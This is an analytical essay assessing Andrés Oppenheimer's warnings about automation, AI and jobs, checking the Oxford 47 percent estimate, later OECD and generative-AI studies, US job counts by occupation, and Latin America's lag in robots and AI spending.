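# Andrés Oppenheimer's warnings about automation, AI and jobs

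## What did Oppenheimer warn of in 2018, and what was the warning based on?

Andrés Oppenheimer is an Argentine-born journalist based in the United States, whose columns on politics, education and technology reach readers across Latin America. In 2018 he published *¡Sálvese quien pueda!* (roughly "every man for himself"), a book about robots, artificial intelligence and technological unemployment, the loss of jobs when machines or software take over paid work. The English edition, *The Robots Are Coming!*, followed in April 2019. People have feared technological unemployment since at least 1811, when English textile workers attacked the new mechanical looms. Over the long run the fear has usually proved wrong, because new industries hired more people than the old ones shed. Oppenheimer asked whether that would continue.

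Oppenheimer left Buenos Aires for the United States in 1976, took a master's degree in journalism at Columbia University and worked for the Associated Press before joining the Miami Herald, where he ran bureaus in Mexico, Colombia and Central America. In 1987 he shared a Pulitzer Prize with the Herald team that uncovered the Iran-Contra affair, the secret US arms sales to Iran that helped pay for a rebel army in Nicaragua. Newspapers such as La Nación in Argentina, Reforma in Mexico and El Comercio in Peru run his column. Two earlier books led up to the one on jobs: *¡Basta de historias!* (2010), about education and what he saw as Latin America's obsession with its past, and *¡Crear o morir!* (2014), about innovation. The Miami Herald listed him as a syndicated columnist in spring 2026 and carried a column of his dated 1 April that year. Americas Quarterly's *Andrés Oppenheimer*, an author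 page from October 2026, describes him as an author, international columnist and CNN en Español anchor with a forthcoming book on Latin America's future.

### The argument of the book

As a reporter, Oppenheimer visited and interviewed people who were building or studying the new machines, then drew his own conclusions. *The Robots Are Coming!* (Oppenheimer, 2019) describes how he started at the University of Oxford and went on to Silicon Valley, New York, Japan, South Korea, Israel and several countries in Europe and Latin America.

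This makes for vivid scenes, but readers cannot judge from a scene how typical it is. At a hotel outside Tokyo, a robot dinosaur in a porter's hat checked Oppenheimer in. Two people ran the 100 rooms at night, and one of them told him that the robots often broke down and needed reprogramming. He saw that the dinosaur did nothing a tablet could not do, and he admitted that he had found no great technical advance. He still concluded that robot-run hotels were coming soon, because owners would find it hard to resist the savings on staff. His first chapter repeatedly moves from "an employer could save money this way" to "it will happen soon", and this is usually the weakest step in the argument.

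Oppenheimer's thesis is milder than his titles. In the prologue he writes that "virtually no profession is safe," but adds that the professions are feeling the effect "at least somewhat". By the end of the first chapter he concludes that some jobs will vanish and the great majority will change. He is hopeful about the future but calls the transition cruel. His publisher, Penguin Random House, presents him as a self-described "cautious optimist" who does not expect mass unemployment. His warning is therefore about the transition, when people lose one kind of work before another exists or before they have learned to do it.

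Oppenheimer expects this transition to be worse than earlier ones, partly because it is faster. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years. He also lists how long various inventions took to reach a quarter of the US population: 46 years for electricity, 26 for television, seven for the internet and four for Facebook. He argues that supermarket cashiers will not have decades to find another trade, as lamplighters did. These adoption times are weaker evidence than they seem, because joining a free website takes a consumer a few minutes, whereas an employer who wants to replace staff has to buy equipment, reorganise the work and sometimes wait for a regulator's approval.

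He takes a second reason from Martin Ford, a former Silicon Valley entrepreneur who wrote *Rise of the Robots*. Ford told him that machines used to transform one industry at a time, so displaced workers could move to another. Software that translates, takes dictation and answers the telephone threatens office staff in every industry at once. This is a better argument than the one from speed because it explains how earlier generations of displaced workers could find new jobs and why later ones might not.

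Oppenheimer also bases his warning on company comparisons. He writes that Kodak employed 140,000 people and was pushed into bankruptcy by Instagram, which had 13 employees, and that Blockbuster, with 60,000, lost to Netflix, which began with 30. These comparisons match a firm at its peak with one near its founding. The claim that Instagram bankrupted Kodak does not hold up, because Instagram opened in October 2010 and Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, after a decade of collapsing film sales. Oppenheimer also cites evidence that technology can create jobs. He reports Apple's figure of 1.9 million US jobs that depend on its app business, compared with 76,000 on its payroll, and the economist James Bessen's finding that the number of textile workers quadrupled between 1830 and 1900, after the introduction of looms that earlier workers had fought.

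Oppenheimer is more certain about inequality than about the number of jobs. He expects a well-educated elite that keeps up with the technology, a second group that sells personal services to the elite (fitness trainers, piano teachers, private chefs), and a third group without work, perhaps living on a state income. This could happen even without a net loss of jobs, as long as the new jobs suit different people from the old ones.

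### How the Oxford study arrived at 47 percent

The book relies most on an estimate that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation. The estimate comes from *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, an engineer who works on machine learning. Oppenheimer opens his prologue with the figure and began his travels by interviewing both men.

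Frey and Osborne took 702 occupations from a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation involves and how much of various skills it needs. With a group of machine-learning researchers at Oxford, they scored 70 of these by hand, choosing cases they felt confident about. An occupation scored 1 if up-to-date computer-controlled equipment could do its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. Osborne told Oppenheimer that 35 occupations scored 1 and 35 scored 0.

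Next they described every occupation by nine measures from the database, chosen because they stood for things that machines did badly at the time:

- finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped or awkward positions;
- originality and knowledge of the fine arts;
- social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for other people.

An algorithm then learned which combinations of the nine measures went with a 1 and which with a 0. It was a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that returns a probability and not a bare yes or no. Frey and Osborne ran it on all 702 occupations, including the 70 they had labelled, and each came out with a score between 0 and 1. They called anything above 0.7 high risk and anything below 0.3 low risk. The headline figure is then simple division:

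share at high risk = (workers in occupations scoring above 0.7) ÷ (all workers)

That came to 47 percent, with 19 percent of workers in the middle band and 33 percent in the low one. The 47 percent figure depends heavily on the cut-off, because an occupation's workers are either all counted or all left out, even when its score is close to the line. The figure includes all drivers of heavy lorries, who scored 0.79, but no drivers of light delivery trucks, who scored 0.69.

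Oppenheimer tells his readers that the two researchers fed the algorithm examples of jobs that automation was already displacing, which makes the exercise sound more empirical than it was. The examples were labelled according to what a group of specialists in 2013 believed machines could do. Frey and Osborne tested the method by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the other half, and it did well. This shows that the algorithm reproduced the specialists' judgement consistently, but the study contains no data on whether that judgement was right.

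Osborne says in the chapter that he and Frey had labelled waiting tables a safe job because they thought personal contact was essential to it. The algorithm scored it among the most automatable, and Osborne concluded that the job was more routine than they had supposed. He may be right, but the algorithm had only nine numbers describing the job, and on those numbers waiters resembled workers whom the specialists had marked as replaceable. It is just as possible that the numbers miss what matters about serving people dinner. The study cannot settle which explanation is correct, and anyone who prefers the algorithm's answer is trusting the specialists' other 69 labels over the one they gave to waiters.

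Oppenheimer quotes many of the individual scores, and several differ from those in the study's appendix.

| Occupation | Score in Oppenheimer's book | Score in the study's appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | 99% |
| Cashiers | 97% | 97% |
| Waiters | up to 97% | 94% |
| Shop salespeople | 97% | 92% |
| Estate agents | 97% | 86% (sales agents), 97% (brokers) |
| Taxi drivers | 96% | 89% |
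| Truck drivers | 96% | 79% (heavy), 69% (light or delivery) |
| Librarians | 99% | 65% (library technicians: 99%) |

Every discrepancy in the table makes the job look more at risk than it did in the study. Some look like figures taken from a neighbouring entry, as with librarians and library technicians, or brokers and the far more numerous sales agents. Others probably come from grouping jobs into bands and giving the whole band its top score. The gap is trivial for waiters but significant for truck drivers. A reader of the book would think truck drivers nearly as exposed as telemarketers, but Frey and Osborne ranked them much lower and left delivery drivers out of the high-risk group.

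### From "at risk" to "will disappear"

Oppenheimer makes a larger slip with the 47 percent figure. In the first sentence of the prologue, he writes that 47 percent of US jobs "are at risk" over the next fifteen to twenty years. A few pages later, he describes the same study as "predicting that 47 percent of current jobs will disappear in the near future". He now presents the risk as a certainty, leaves out the United States, and gives a vaguer and shorter time span. The original Spanish prologue has the same discrepancy, so it did not come from the translation.

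Only the first version matches what Frey and Osborne did. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They asked whether jobs could technically be automated over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". Whether an employer then automates depends on the machine's cost relative to the wage, regulation, public resistance, and how quickly the engineering problems are solved. Frey and Osborne named these factors but did not model them. They also left out the jobs that new technology creates and the possibility that an existing job continues with different tasks.

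A score of 97 percent for cashiers means that, based on the nine measures, the algorithm estimated a 0.97 probability that cashiers belonged with the jobs specialists had called automatable. It does not mean that 97 percent of cashiers will lose their jobs, or that the occupation has a 97 percent chance of disappearing by some date.

Oppenheimer could have avoided the mistake by drawing on what his interviewees told him. Frey said he was forecasting an increasingly polarised world, with a few new jobs in technology and many poorly paid ones in personal services, more than a world of unemployed people. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher known for his book on superintelligent machines, liked the method but advised against putting much trust in any particular figure, including the 47 percent. Both remarks are in the first chapter, and they fit Oppenheimer's own conclusion that most jobs will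 change and survive. The stronger claim appears in the prologue, and many readers get no further.

### Lower estimates, and a second look by the authors

Other economists had objected to the 47 percent estimate before Oppenheimer's book came out. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn argued that machines take over tasks but seldom whole occupations, and that two people with the same job title may do very different work. They used an international survey in which workers reported what they did at work. Frey and Osborne had given shop salespeople a score of 92 percent, but only 4 percent of the salespeople in the survey worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Arntz and her colleagues estimated how the Oxford scores related to the tasks workers reported, then calculated a score for each worker. Using the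 same 70 percent threshold, they estimated that 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk, instead of 47 percent.

Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini repeated the exercise for the OECD in 2018 with more countries. They went back to the original hand-made labels but trained their model on individual workers in the labelled occupations. They estimated that 14 percent of jobs across 32 countries were at high risk. Another 32 percent had a risk between 50 and 70 percent, which they took to mean large changes in how people do the job. Together, the two groups make up nearly half of all jobs. That total is close to the Oxford figure but has a different meaning, because it includes jobs expected to change, and it is fairly close to Oppenheimer's own conclusion about such jobs.

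The lower estimates of 9 and 14 percent are also open to question, so they do not prove that 47 percent is wrong. Frey and Osborne replied that Arntz and her colleagues had let workers' personal characteristics, such as age, sex and education, influence the result, although a machine's ability to do a task does not depend on who does it now. Both OECD papers also rely on the Oxford specialists' opinions, one through the scores and the other through the labels. Starting from the same judgements about what machines can do, a researcher gets 47 percent by scoring occupations and about 9 percent by scoring workers. Because a reasonable change of method changes the estimate that much, it cannot support the claim that "47 percent of jobs will disappear".

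All of these estimates rest on what specialists in 2013 thought machines could not do. Generative AI, which produces text, code, images or sound on request, can now do some of those things. Frey and Osborne reappraised their work in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, first circulated in 2023. They accept that originality and social skill no longer protect a job as they once assumed, at least where the contact takes place through a screen. They expect face-to-face dealings and long-standing relationships to keep their value, and they still regard physical work in messy surroundings as hard to automate. They do not replace the 47 percent with a new estimate. They think the tools of that time would more often let less skilled people do work that used to need an expert, which would bring experts more competition and lower pay but not necessarily fewer jobs.

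That also affects a rule of thumb Osborne gave Oppenheimer, that the risk falls as education and skill rise. Much of the rest of the book is advice to study more, which depends on this rule.

### Two forecasts that have come due

The Oxford study has no date at which anyone could declare it right or wrong. Two other forecasts in Oppenheimer's first chapter do.

He cites a Forbes headline about a forecast by Forrester, a market research firm, that automation would eliminate 9 percent of US jobs in 2018. That would have been about 13 million of the roughly 149 million jobs on US payrolls. Official figures show that payrolls instead grew by more than two million that year and that unemployment ended the year at 3.9 percent. Overall growth could hide heavy job losses, so layoffs are a better check. US employers laid off or discharged about 22 million people in 2018, which is ordinary turnover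 and close to the 2017 figure. An extra 13 million layoffs would have pushed the total far higher. The forecast was wrong, and it had largely failed by the time the English edition was published.

The other forecast comes from a 2013 report on disruptive technologies by the consultancy McKinsey. Oppenheimer writes that McKinsey warned that between 110 and 140 million office workers and professionals would be left without work by 2025. If that had been the forecast, it would have failed too. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, put world unemployment in 2025 at about 5 percent, which is low by the standards of recent decades. That was fewer than 190 million people, in all occupations and for all reasons.

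McKinsey, however, estimated only how much work software could take on by 2025, which it put at the output of 110 to 140 million full-time workers. If software does a third of what each of three accountants used to do, that adds one full-time worker to McKinsey's total, but all three accountants may still be employed, perhaps with more clients than before. Nobody has measured this work in a way that would show whether the estimate came true. Oppenheimer treated the estimate as a number of people without jobs, as he did with the 47 percent.

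## Which professions did he expect machines to take over, and what has happened to them?

Oppenheimer seldom predicted that a whole profession would vanish. He expected far fewer jobs for waiters, cashiers and shop staff. He mostly expected machines to take over the routine work of journalists, lawyers, doctors and teachers, and leave the rest to people. But he thought the occupations of bank teller and tax accountant might disappear altogether.

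The table compares the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' job counts for each occupation in May 2018, the year of the Spanish edition, with those for May 2024. The counts are rounded. The table also includes the risk score that Frey and Osborne gave each occupation in the Oxford study.

| Occupation | Oxford score | Jobs in 2018 | Jobs in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 98% | 470,000 | 340,000 |
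| Cashiers | 97% | 3.6 million | just over 3.1 million |
| Restaurant cooks | 96% | 1.3 million | over 1.4 million |
| Waiters | 94% | 2.6 million | 2.3 million |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | under 1.3 million | over 1.4 million |
| Paralegals | 94% | 310,000 | over 350,000 |
| Shop salespeople | 92% | 4.4 million | 3.8 million |
| Journalists | 11% | just over 40,000 | just over 40,000 |
| Lawyers | 4% | 640,000 | over 730,000 |
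| Primary school teachers | under 1% | 1.4 million | 1.4 million |

Seven of these occupations scored above 90 percent. Four of them shrank and three grew, so the score was a poor predictor of what happened over those six years. The comparison is limited because the Oxford study set no deadline and the counts stop before the much stronger AI models of 2025 and 2026.

### Restaurants and shops

Oppenheimer was very confident that machines would take over restaurant work, but his evidence was thin. At a branch of the Hamazushi sushi chain in Tokyo, a small humanoid robot called Pepper assigned him a table, he ordered on a tablet, and a conveyor belt brought the food. The manager would not let him into the kitchen but eventually conceded that machines made the sushi. Oppenheimer and his friends estimated that about four employees were looking after some 250 diners. He also cites the chain's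 own figures of 454 restaurants, 466 permanent employees and about 21,600 part-timers, which is almost 50 people per restaurant. Most of them worked short shifts, so a visitor would see only a few at a time, but the chain clearly still depended on human labour.

Most of his American examples did badly. At Eatsa, in San Francisco, he ordered from a screen and collected his food from a glass locker, and the one visible employee told him business was going wonderfully. Eatsa closed most of its outlets in October 2017, before the book came out, and the last in 2019. Zume, whose robots helped make pizzas that baked in the delivery van, gave up pizza in 2020 and went out of business in 2023. Spyce, a Boston restaurant with a robotic kitchen, did better. The salad chain Sweetgreen bought it in 2021 and installed its machines in some branches, where people still prepare the ingredients and finish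 the dishes. By January 2019, the robot hotel chain in his first chapter had retired more than half the robots at its original hotel because they were making extra work for the staff.

Part of the problem was that Oppenheimer mostly interviewed founders, executives and engineers, who had reasons to believe in their machines, and few of the workers concerned. A cook could have told him how much kitchen work lies outside the one task a robot performs in a demonstration. There were more restaurant cooks in 2024 than in 2018, and fewer waiters. Ordering screens probably account for some of the fall in waiters, but the pandemic also closed dining rooms in 2020 and moved much of the trade to takeaway, so the count cannot show how much the screens contributed.

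His predictions about shops were more accurate, mainly because he saw online selling as a more immediate threat than robots. Over six years, the number of salespeople fell by roughly 600,000 and the number of cashiers by nearly half a million. Self-checkout, an old technology that leaves the scanning to the customer, had the most effect at the till. He was excited by a more advanced version, Amazon's cashierless Go shop, and cited press reports of a plan to open 2,000 within ten years. Amazon opened a few dozen and announced in January 2026 that it would close them all.

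Oppenheimer presents both sides of the debate over whether online selling destroys more jobs than it creates. Rex Nutting, a financial columnist, argued that every job Amazon created eliminated two or three elsewhere. Michael Mandel and Bret Swanson, in a study for a technology industry group, calculated that e-commerce had added 355,000 US jobs between 2007 and 2017, while physical shops had lost 51,000. Oppenheimer notes who paid for that study and does not take a side. Later figures favour Mandel and Swanson on the total. Between 2018 and 2025, retail employment fell only slightly from just under 16 million, while warehouses added more than half a million jobs. But those new jobs do little for a shop assistant in a town without a warehouse, which fits Oppenheimer's fear that they would suit different people.

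### Bank staff

In a Tokyo branch of Mizuho bank, another Pepper asked Oppenheimer some questions, recommended an insurance policy and sent him to a human employee to buy it. He judged that the robot had done half the work of a receptionist and an insurance seller. But he thought bank staff were in more danger from telephones, websites and the decline of cash, which he expected to close their branches. This was the better forecast. SoftBank stopped making Pepper in 2020. The number of US tellers fell by more than a quarter between 2018 and 2024, and the Bureau expects the decline to continue.

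Bank branches and jobs have not disappeared as fast as Oppenheimer expected. He relied on Antony Jenkins, a former head of Barclays, who predicted in 2015 that the number of branches and bank employees might fall by as much as half within ten years. Oppenheimer keeps the "as much as" in his chapter on banking but drops it in the first chapter, where he adds that Jenkins was not exaggerating. He also cites a projection by the World Bank and Citi that the United States would lose 33 percent of its branches between 2014 and 2025. The actual loss was about a fifth. US banks employed about two million people in both 2015 and 2024. They needed fewer tellers but hired more people for other work, such as technology and regulatory compliance.

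### Journalists and translators

Oppenheimer worked as a journalist, and his chapter on journalism is the most careful of those on single professions. He describes Heliograf, software the Washington Post used to cover about 500 races in the 2016 US elections. Reporters wrote background paragraphs and template sentences for different outcomes in advance. On election night, the software took in the results, chose the matching sentences and updated the articles as votes were counted. In 2012, relying only on people, the paper had covered about 15 percent of the congressional contests, so Heliograf mostly produced articles that nobody would otherwise have written. Similarly, an algorithm trained on moderators' past decisions let the New York Times open 80 percent of its articles to comments, up from 10 percent.

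Oppenheimer concluded that computers would extend what journalists can do rather than replace them, though many would lose their jobs. By his figures, the number of US journalists had already fallen 38 percent in a decade, to 41,000. It has since stayed close to that level. The earlier drop happened mainly because advertisers left newspapers for Google and Facebook, and had little to do with machines that write. Oppenheimer explains this well, but he still counts journalism among the professions hit hardest by automation, which confuses the loss of advertising revenue with the automation of reporters' work.

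The Washington Post shows the same difference. Oppenheimer said technology had revived the newspaper, but he wondered how much of the revival came from public interest in news about Donald Trump. His doubt was justified. Readers left, the paper lost tens of millions of dollars a year, and in February 2026 it laid off about a third of its staff.

Translators are a clearer case of replacement. Oppenheimer used to write his column in English and edit a freelance translator's Spanish version. In late 2016, when the freelancers were unavailable, someone at the Miami Herald put the column through Google Translate. He laughed at the idea, but editing the result took him no longer than usual. Soon afterwards the paper stopped sending his columns to freelancers, and he wondered what had become of them. US employment of interpreters and translators, including the self-employed, was about 75,000 in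 both 2018 and 2024, but it might have grown without machine translation. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared local labour markets across the United States and found that translators' employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that without Google Translate, about 28,000 more translating jobs would have appeared between 2010 and 2023.

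A software executive also told Oppenheimer that computer keyboards would disappear within five to ten years because people would dictate everything. Oppenheimer doubted that he would give up his own. Most of that time has passed, and office workers still type.

### Lawyers and accountants

In 2016 DLA Piper, one of the world's largest law firms, began using software to analyse company contracts and suggest corrections, work that newly hired lawyers had done. Websites such as LegalZoom were selling simple contracts and even divorces directly to the public. From these examples Oppenheimer inferred that lawyers who did routine work would lose their jobs to technology, as travel agents had. He identified the right tasks, since generative AI is good at reading contracts, searching documents and drafting standard texts. But he was wrong about the jobs, at least by 2024. The numbers of lawyers,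 paralegals and accountants had each grown by more than a tenth, although he had thought some accountants might disappear too.

This has two possible explanations. Cheaper legal and accounting work may attract more clients, much as James Bessen found that cheaper cloth brought weavers more customers. Or the firms may not have reorganised yet, since most began using generative AI only in 2023 or later. The employment figures to 2024 don't show which is right. In August 2025 the Bureau projected that the number of lawyers and accountants would keep growing slowly until 2034, while the number of paralegals would stay flat.

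Oppenheimer extended the argument to judges, on weaker grounds. He cites research by Shai Danziger and colleagues on eight Israeli judges, who granted about two-thirds of requests early in a session, far fewer as the hours passed, and many again after a meal. A machine does not get hungry, so Oppenheimer suggests that it could be fairer. In his heading he calls them traffic judges, but they ruled on prisoners' parole requests. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out in 2011 that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come just before the break. Even if hunger did sway the judges, an algorithm trained on their rulings could inherit their other faults.

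### Doctors, and the Swedish mammography trial

The investor Vinod Khosla predicted that technology would replace 80 percent of what doctors do, beginning with diagnosis. Oppenheimer took this seriously but expected doctors to remain, more as advisers and coordinators of care than as diagnosticians or surgeons. They would explain the machine's findings and, as he put it, hold the patient's hand.

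His two main examples failed. He wrote that IBM's Watson was already making many of the diagnoses at the best US hospitals. In fact, Watson suggested cancer treatments, some of which doctors found unsafe, and IBM sold most of its health business in 2022. He also described Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine that sedated colonoscopy patients for a fraction of an anaesthetist's price. The company had announced in 2016, two years before his book came out, that it would stop selling the machine.

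His forecast now has the best support in image reading. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, the usual practice there. In the other group, AI first scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. Interim results had already shown that using AI cut the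 reading workload by 44 percent.

A radiologist in such a programme reads far fewer images and spends more of the day on difficult ones. This is the change of tasks that Oppenheimer foresaw, except that in the trial people still made the diagnosis. The effect on jobs is much less certain. The 44 percent applies to readings of screening mammograms, which are a small part of radiology, and most of the saving came from dropping the second reader. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads a mammogram, so there is no second reader to drop. A hospital with a backlog may also use the time saved to examine more patients. Demand for radiologists had not collapsed by 2025. Deena Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), reported a record 1,208 training places in US diagnostic radiology that year and a rise in average pay of about 48 percent since 2015.

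### Teachers and factory workers

Oppenheimer predicted that machines would help teachers more than replace them. His main example was Professor Einstein, a talking doll 35 centimetres tall, whose makers promised that it could explain a lesson in dozens of ways without losing patience. The robot malfunctioned when Oppenheimer interviewed it on television, but he still thought that such machines would at least help children with their homework. Chatbots now do that for many pupils without a robot body, and they can just as readily write the homework for them.

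By September 2025 the idea had reached schools near his home. Oppenheimer wrote a column on the arrival of AI-powered schools in Florida, under a headline asking whether they were a revolution or a risk for children. The best-known chain of these schools, Alpha School, has a campus in Miami. Its pupils study the core subjects with adaptive software for about two hours a day, and adults called guides motivate them and run workshops for the rest. The school still needs adults, but their role is different. Because parents choose the school and pay high fees, good test results there would not show that the software could do the same for an ordinary class. The number of teachers has hardly changed, as expected, since it depends on how many children there are and how many teachers a state will pay for.

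Factory work was the oldest case of automation in the book. Oppenheimer repeats a robotics industry joke that the factory of the future will employ a man to feed a dog, and the dog to keep the man away from the machines. There is solid evidence that robots have eliminated factory jobs. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, economists whom he cites on how robots affected voting, estimated that each additional robot per thousand US workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points. But US manufacturing employment fell most sharply between 2000 and 2010, from about 17 million to under 12 million, when Chinese competition and a deep recession also contributed. Since the book appeared, American factories have installed more than 30,000 robots in a typical year, and manufacturing employment was close to 12.7 million in both 2018 and 2025.

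### Does more education still mean less risk?

The employment figures to 2024 broadly fit Osborne's rule that the risk falls as education rises. The occupations that shrank, such as cashiers and tellers, require little formal education, while most lawyers and accountants, whose numbers grew, have degrees. Restaurant cooks are the exception, since they need no degree but their numbers did not fall.

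By contrast, Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and colleagues found in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) that exposure to generative AI was generally higher in better-paid jobs and in those that require a degree. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up; it is not a forecast of job loss. The researchers counted a task as exposed if a language model, alone or with software built around it, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. About 80 percent of US workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and about 19 percent had jobs in which at least half were. Tax preparers and writers were among the most exposed, and cooks and other manual workers among the least.

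That estimate rests on human and machine judgements about what AI could do, much as the Oxford study rested on its specialists' labels. For *Working with AI* (2025), Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft instead analysed 200,000 of people's conversations with the company's chatbot. They matched what users asked for, and what the chatbot did, to the activities that make up each occupation. Translators ranked as the most affected, with writers and journalists also high on the list, while dishwashers and nursing assistants were among the least affected. Such data overrepresent desk work, because people use the chatbot at a desk, but the two methods lead to the same main conclusion.

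Oppenheimer was right that automation would reach educated office workers, at a time in 2018 when many readers still thought of it as a problem for factories, but he had the order wrong. He expected physical robots to replace the staff of restaurants and hotel lobbies first, while creative and highly educated people had time to adapt. Instead, software could write, translate and summarise before any affordable robot could clear a table. Osborne's rule dated from a time when computers could handle routine procedures but not language, and it became unreliable once they could handle both.

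Educated workers will not necessarily be the first to lose their jobs now. A lawyer who can draft documents in half the time may take on twice as many clients, and someone must still be responsible for the work. Graduates also tend to find new work more easily than cashiers do, as Osborne told Oppenheimer. If exposure to AI does lead to job losses, the first signs should appear in hiring, because a firm can stop recruiting beginners long before it dismisses anyone. Economists have therefore looked most closely at young workers.

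## Why did he expect Latin America to be hit harder, and what did he advise?

The job counts so far are for the United States, but Oppenheimer wrote mainly for Latin Americans. In an interview for Americas Quarterly's *Is Latin America Ready for the Robot Revolution?*, he said automation would hurt Mexico and other countries in the region much more than some richer ones. His reasons were that robots were becoming cheap, Latin American factories had few of them, and hardly any of the region's presidents took the issue seriously.

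### Cheap robots, and few of them in Latin America

The consultancy Bain & Company calculated that an industrial robot cost as much as 5.3 years of a worker's salary in 2010, but only 1.5 years' salary by 2016. Oppenheimer explains in his book why this threatens poorer countries in particular. Multinationals had moved production to China, Mexico and Bangladesh because wages there were lower. Once robots do most of the work, cheap labour matters less, and a company can produce close to its customers. Carl Benedikt Frey, co-author of the Oxford study, told him that China, Mexico and the middle-income countries of South America would suffer most.

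Oppenheimer illustrated the problem with a story about Mauricio Macri, then president of Argentina. Macri was reportedly hopeful about a $20 million investment in a new brewery until he learned that it would employ 22 people. Oppenheimer compared that to the staff of an empanada delivery shop. The investment works out at about $900,000 per job, so a government can't count on a new factory to employ many people. But the story is weak evidence about the effect of recent robots, since breweries were highly mechanised long before 2018. The 22 jobs also don't include the farmers and drivers who depend on the plant.

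The book also quotes World Bank estimates that automation threatens 64 percent of jobs in Argentina, 65 percent in Panama and 69 percent in Ecuador, compared with 47 percent in the United States. The American figure matches the Oxford one because the World Bank applied the Oxford scores to each country's mix of occupations. The same World Bank report gave lower estimates that allowed for technology spreading more slowly in poorer countries, but Oppenheimer doesn't mention them. He does warn that the percentages can mislead, since China, at 77 percent, was buying robots fast enough to stay competitive.

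Robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, supports his point about China. The book gives 2015 figures of 531 in South Korea, 176 in the United States, 49 in China, 33 in Mexico, 16 in Argentina and 11 in Brazil. By the time of the interview, China's density had nearly doubled to 97, while Mexico's had risen only to 36, according to the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body.

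The gap has widened since. In 2023 the federation counted 470 robots per 10,000 factory workers in China and 162 worldwide, and no Latin American country came close to the world average. In 2024 Chinese factories installed about 295,000 robots, more than half of the world's total, while Mexican factories installed about 5,600. China has perhaps a dozen times as many factory workers as Mexico, but it installed more than fifty times as many robots.

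Oppenheimer predicted that automation would bring factories back to their home countries, but this has yet to happen on any large scale. His main example was Adidas, which had opened a robotic factory in Bavaria that could make a pair of shoes in five hours. Adidas closed that factory and a similar one in the United States by April 2020 and passed the technology to suppliers in Asia. US imports of goods from Mexico grew from about $345 billion in 2018 to just over $500 billion in 2024. US tariffs on Chinese goods explain part of that growth, so it doesn't show that robots are harmless to Mexico.

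### Call centres and the gap in AI

By 2025 Oppenheimer was more worried about software. In a column that year, *The AI revolution is leaving Latin America behind*, he called the region's lag in AI its biggest threat. Latin America produces 6.3 percent of the world's output but accounts for only 1.6 percent of investment in AI.

He took the figures from a study for ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region. *Impacto económico de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (Jung and Katz, 2025) puts the region's AI spending in 2023 at 2.6 billion dollars, against 76 billion in the United States. Between 2019 and 2023, spending fell in Brazil, Argentina, Colombia and Peru. The measure covers servers, software and paid cloud services, so it excludes the use of free chatbots. Although the region's companies and governments spend little on AI, its people use it readily enough. According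 to the 2025 edition of the Latin American AI Index, the region had 11 percent of the world's internet users and made 14 percent of the visits to leading AI services.

Luis von Ahn, the Guatemalan-born co-founder of the language app Duolingo, told Oppenheimer that he knew of no large language model developed in Latin America. A partial exception was Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company that had been adapting foreign models to Portuguese since 2023. Von Ahn was more troubled that some countries were still investing in call centres, which he thought were likely to vanish within five years. He wanted them to build AI applications for farming and tourism instead, because people would still travel and eat foods such as avocados.

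Raúl Katz, who co-wrote the ECLAC study, agreed that those industries were valuable but did not think they would let the region avoid adopting AI. A farmer who wants higher yields can use AI to measure soil moisture and work out how much seed and fertiliser to buy. Katz wanted firms of every kind to use it in billing, logistics and distribution. Oppenheimer agreed with him and warned that if the region did not adopt AI, it faced massive job losses, slower growth and a new wave of migration.

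Von Ahn's deadline falls in about 2030, so it is too early to judge his forecast. Call centres are exposed to AI, however. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2023), studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that those with an AI assistant resolved some 14 percent more problems per hour. The least experienced agents gained most. If the number of calls stays the same, a gain of that size means call centres need fewer agents, but still most of them.

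*Voices of change* (2026), a study published on the OECD's AI policy site, offers early evidence from the region. It draws on more than 60 interviews with workers, managers, unions and business associations in Mexico, Chile, Colombia, Argentina and Costa Rica. The researchers chose industries highly exposed to AI, including call centres, graphic design, journalism and software. They found limited adoption, changing tasks and higher expectations for each person's output, but no clear evidence of mass job loss. Interviews can't show how many jobs were lost, and about 60 across five countries could easily miss a firm that has quietly stopped hiring. They are better at explaining why managers who could replace workers haven't done so, and the reasons here included small firms' lack of money and skills.

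The ECLAC study's estimate of what AI adds to the economy deserves caution. Jung and Katz compared 26 countries between 2019 and 2023 and found that a 1 percent rise in AI spending was associated with a 0.036 percent rise in GDP. For Mexico, they calculate that about $200 million in extra spending raised GDP by about $21 billion, or more than $100 for every dollar spent. That return is hard to believe. Countries that spend more on AI are probably also doing other things that help them grow.

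They also conclude that AI makes workers with degrees more productive and may replace those without. Their model let AI raise the productivity of machinery and skilled labour but not of unskilled labour, so it could not have shown a benefit like the one Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found among novices.

### The case that the region may lose less

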